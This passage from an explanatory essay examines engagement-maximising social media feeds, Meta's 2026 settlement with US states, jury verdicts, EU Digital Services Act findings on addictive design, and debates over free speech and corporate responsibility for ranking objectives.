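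Surveys rely on users' own judgement, but they can be more paternalistic than they seem because the company chooses the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former employees say that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but it would be more honest to defend the policy openly than to present it as what users asked for.

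Partnership on AI suggests offering a choice of feeds from different organisations, so that someone could pick one designed by the BBC, or by a doctor for health information. This answers the objection for people who choose. Most people probably won't, so the default still matters, and a modest aim for it is easier to defend than a theory of the good life. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works", because it can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but would find it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing. Few people would call reducing such contact paternalistic.

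Some changes override users' wishes for other people's sake, which needs a different defence. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding reliable news made people less hostile to their opponents but gave them a slightly worse experience of the platforms. If the company defends the change on the grounds that a less divided country benefits everyone, it is asking users to accept that worse experience for a public benefit, not claiming to know what is best for each of them. Users could reasonably reply that voters and the law should decide this.

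## Who chooses the goal

The company that owns a feed chooses what the feed maximises, and most of the pressures on that company favour engagement. Voters and courts have only recently had much say in the choice.

### Advertising, metrics and targets

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), and nearly all of it came from advertising. Advertisers pay to reach people while they are using the app, so a longer session gives Meta more chances to show an advert. If revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a change that reduced total time by 1% would cost Meta about $2 billion a year. The real figure could be lower, because Meta could show more adverts per minute and because some minutes are worth little to advertisers.

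Few employees make decisions about $2 billion directly. They work towards internal targets, which can favour engagement even if nobody in the company wishes users harm. Suppose a team has six months to raise time spent by 0.5%. One change would add 0.6% but make users slightly less satisfied. Another would make them much more satisfied but add only 0.1%. The team launches the first and meets its target. A colleague who objects has to show that the loss in satisfaction matters more, usually with noisier data than the team has on time spent.

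Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and longstanding critic of the company, testified in August 2026 that it consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety at the same trial. But Béjar's account fits the internal memo about Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, according to which Zuckerberg would not launch a fix that lowered the metric too much.

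### Why one company may not move alone

A company that gives up engagement-based ranking may lose users to one that keeps it. The table shows invented annual profits, in billions of dollars, for two rival apps.

| | B ranks by engagement | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A ranks by engagement | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 12, B earns 7 |
| A gives it up | A earns 7, B earns 12 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

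A and B each earn more by ranking for engagement, whatever the other does. Neither would welcome a rule that stopped both from doing so, since each would earn 9 instead of 10.

Now suppose that lawsuits cost any company that ranks by engagement 2 a year. If both companies keep ranking that way, each earns 8, so both would prefer a joint rule against it that left each with 9. But neither will stop alone, because it would then earn only 7. If lawsuits cost 4 a year, each company earns more by stopping, even if its rival doesn't. In this example, moderate legal pressure makes companies want a common rule, and only strong pressure makes them act alone.

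Meta's public position resembles the middle case. After settling with the states in August 2026, it published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections for teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Meta's admission that "we cannot do it alone". News From The States reports that Meta also said teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another".

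There is some evidence for this, since adults whom researchers paid to leave Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. However, Meta also has an interest in making its competitors bear the same costs. The argument is also weaker for modest changes to ranking than for a time limit. Moving hostile posts down people's feeds on X did not significantly reduce engagement, and after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, its watch time recovered within three months. A company can probably make many such improvements without waiting for its rivals.

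### The American verdicts

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit over harm to young people. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a young user and awarded $6 million. According to Scientific American (2026), the jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and the companies appealed in July.

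The $6 million award is tiny for Meta, which made about that much in revenue every 16 minutes in 2025. It matters more as a guide to what other juries might do, since 1,000 similar awards would cost $6 billion. The penalties in New Mexico also grew. In August, a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, Tech Policy Press reported.

Both awards make harm more expensive for a company. The company may respond by changing its ranking formula, but neither award requires that, and it could choose a cheaper response, such as a warning label.

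### What Meta agreed to change

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

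Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, after pressing lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. States that had sued in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, had to seek approval there. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits against Meta.

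Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors. The table draws on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and on New Jersey's summary in *Statement by Governor Mikie Sherrill on Historic Multistate Settlement with Meta* (Sherrill, 2026).

| Term | Meta alone | If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
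| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the daily limit | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment to the states | $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

A parent can lift the daily limit, although some reports call it a "hard cap". Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and silence notifications during school hours, unless a parent decides otherwise.

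The limits in the right-hand column are meant to solve the problem of moving alone, because Meta accepts stricter limits only if its rivals do. The condition can also lapse if a new competitor appears. Bansal and Hendrix explain that a similar app would count as one if it had at least 5 million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. The negotiators were evidently concerned that teenagers would switch to other apps.

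### Whether the settlement touches ranking

The published terms do not require Meta to change the weights in its default feed, but it must offer teenagers an alternative feed of posts from accounts they follow or are connected with, newest first. IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens* calls this "the boring feed option" and notes that Meta must prompt new teenage users about it within ten days of their joining. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that parents can make it the default for their child.

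More people may use the non-personalised feed if they are prompted to or their parents encourage it than if the setting is hidden in a menu. But most teenagers will probably stay with the personalised feed, given that fewer than 1% of people hid like counts when Meta let them. Those who switch won't necessarily see better posts, since chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content in the 2020 election experiments.

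The settlement also requires Meta to maintain and improve measures that protect teenagers from bullying and from content that promotes eating disorders or self-harm. These measures limit which posts the feed may show, but the ranker can still select the most engaging of the rest.

A time limit reduces harm without changing the recommender's goal. In the earlier example with three videos, ten minutes of insults left the viewer worse off by 3, while a six-minute brake guide left the viewer better off by 4. Someone who watches three hours of insults loses 54, and a two-hour limit reduces the loss to 36. Two hours of brake guides would bring a gain of 80, but a ranker that maximises minutes does not favour them. The limit does reduce Meta's incentive to make the feed harder to put down, because doing so adds no minutes that day once a teenager is going to reach two hours anyway.

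Jennifer King of Stanford points out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says it relies too much on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Both criticisms seem fair, though the limits on night-time use could still help teenagers sleep, whatever the feed is designed to maximise.

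New York's SAFE for Kids Act intervenes more directly by barring platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without parental consent. This roughly means a feed that uses data about them to choose posts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General* compares New York's rules with the settlement, under which Meta only has to offer an alternative. The Act instead makes the unpersonalised feed the default. But it doesn't specify what a company's feed should maximise for minors whose parents consent to personalisation.

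The money gives Meta less incentive to improve its feed than the total suggests. Spread evenly over ten years, the guaranteed $12.1 billion is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, and the maximum is about 0.9%. More importantly, Meta owes this money whether its feed improves or gets worse. Because the sum is fixed and covers past conduct, it encourages Meta to reduce harmful hours only by suggesting what future lawsuits might cost, while a payment that rose with each additional harmful hour would give Meta a direct reason to reduce them.

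### European rules and cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act does not specify what a recommender should maximise. Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in plain language, the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. They must assess whether their systems could seriously harm people's physical or mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include adapting the recommender.

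A large platform could therefore obey the Act and still rank by engagement, provided it disclosed this, offered an alternative and dealt adequately with the risks. The Act limits what the feed may do in order to protect wellbeing, but it does not require the ranking score to include wellbeing.

The European Commission has begun to test how strict that limit is. On 6 February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. It listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system" among the addictive features, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called this account "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

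The Commission wants TikTok to turn off features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. It found TikTok's existing time-management tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents needed time and skill to set them up. The American settlement partly avoids the problem with parental controls because its limits apply until a parent removes them.

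On 10 July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, as Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Stanciuc, 2026). It told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to 6% of its annual revenue, the maximum under the Act. Stanciuc puts that maximum at $12 billion. Such a fine would be roughly as large as the guaranteed part of the American settlement, but Meta wouldn't have ten years to pay it.

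The newest regulatory step comes closest to addressing the ranking objective. On 6 November, the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In a rabbit hole, a feed shows someone interested in, say, extreme dieting more and more videos about it. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

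The problem in a rabbit hole is which videos the system selects, so turning off autoplay would not fix it. TikTok would have to change how it selects them, perhaps by limiting how many similar videos appear in a row or by giving less weight to watch time on sensitive subjects. The limit would add another rule but keep the old objective, whereas the lower weight would change the objective.

Preliminary findings are not final decisions. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding* explains that TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments negotiated with the company, as it did in December 2025 with a separate inquiry into TikTok's advertising.

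### Liability and lawful speech

Techdirt, a technology blog, is among the critics who argue that holding platforms liable for addictive design threatens lawful speech. On this view, infinite scroll harms people only because of the posts it shows, since hardly anyone would get hooked on an endless feed of railway timetables, so a jury that punishes a platform for infinite scroll is punishing it for showing those posts. Platforms might respond by removing anything risky, including posts in which people help one another recover from eating disorders. A single lawsuit might also close a small forum, whereas Meta can survive a very large settlement.

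In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta asked a federal court to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, arguing that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The usual reply is that a platform's design is different from the content its users post. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230, the federal law that partly protects platforms from liability for what users post, does not automatically block claims about how a company designs its own product. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) says this ruling helped bring about the settlement.

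One way to test the reply is to keep the posts the same. Suppose two groups of teenagers have identical feeds, but only one gets notifications at 2 a.m. If that group sleeps worse, the notifications are the cause, and the platform can stop sending them without removing any posts. The distinction between posts and the features that deliver them works well for notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll.

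Changing how much a ranking system weights replies moves some posts up and others down, so it changes what people read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards about content. The court expressly left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim that its ranking is expression than one that promotes what it considers worthwhile. If courts accept that reasoning, an indifferent objective would be easier to regulate than a humane one.

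A law can also restrict the signals a ranker uses without favouring any opinion. A ban on using minors' watch time, for example, would apply equally to posts from the left and the right. It would still affect some subjects more than others, so the speech objection remains, but it is much weaker than if officials decided which posts were good for people. The objection is strongest against open-ended liability, where a company can't tell in advance which feed would be lawful.

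This may be one reason the settlement does not change the default ranking. A company can consent to terms that a court might not let a legislature impose, a point IAPP makes about the settlement's ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Changing the ranking would have been more intrusive and would presumably have cost Meta more.

### Indifferent software and informed people

An indifferent recommender will not change course because of a report that it is harming people, but the people who run it can read the report and change the score. Suppose a mapping company receives a report that its route planner is sending lorries past a primary school. The planner will keep doing so because its score counts only travel time. The company may have overlooked the problem before the report arrived, but if it reads the report and leaves the score unchanged, it is choosing to let the lorries continue.

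Much of the litigation concerns decisions of this kind. The states alleged that Meta kept promoting its products after its own research had found that they harmed young people, which Meta denies. The Los Angeles jury found negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that does not require intent to harm. The software could not have been negligent, because a warning about teenagers' health would not have changed what it was maximising, but its builders could have acted on such a warning.

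Competition explains why a company might keep such an objective, and may partly excuse it, but people still choose it. At Meta, the choice is unusually easy to attribute to Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of shareholders' votes and investors cannot force him to put revenue first. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018, he accepted that people were expected to spend less time on it. In most companies responsibility is harder to assign. An engineer chooses a weight to meet a target that a manager set, and the manager may never have seen the research on users' health.

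People outside the company can influence the decision only if they know what the feed is doing. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and the auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may never see the data. Béjar wants independent researchers to measure how much harm young people experience, because otherwise Meta will be judged by figures it supplies itself.
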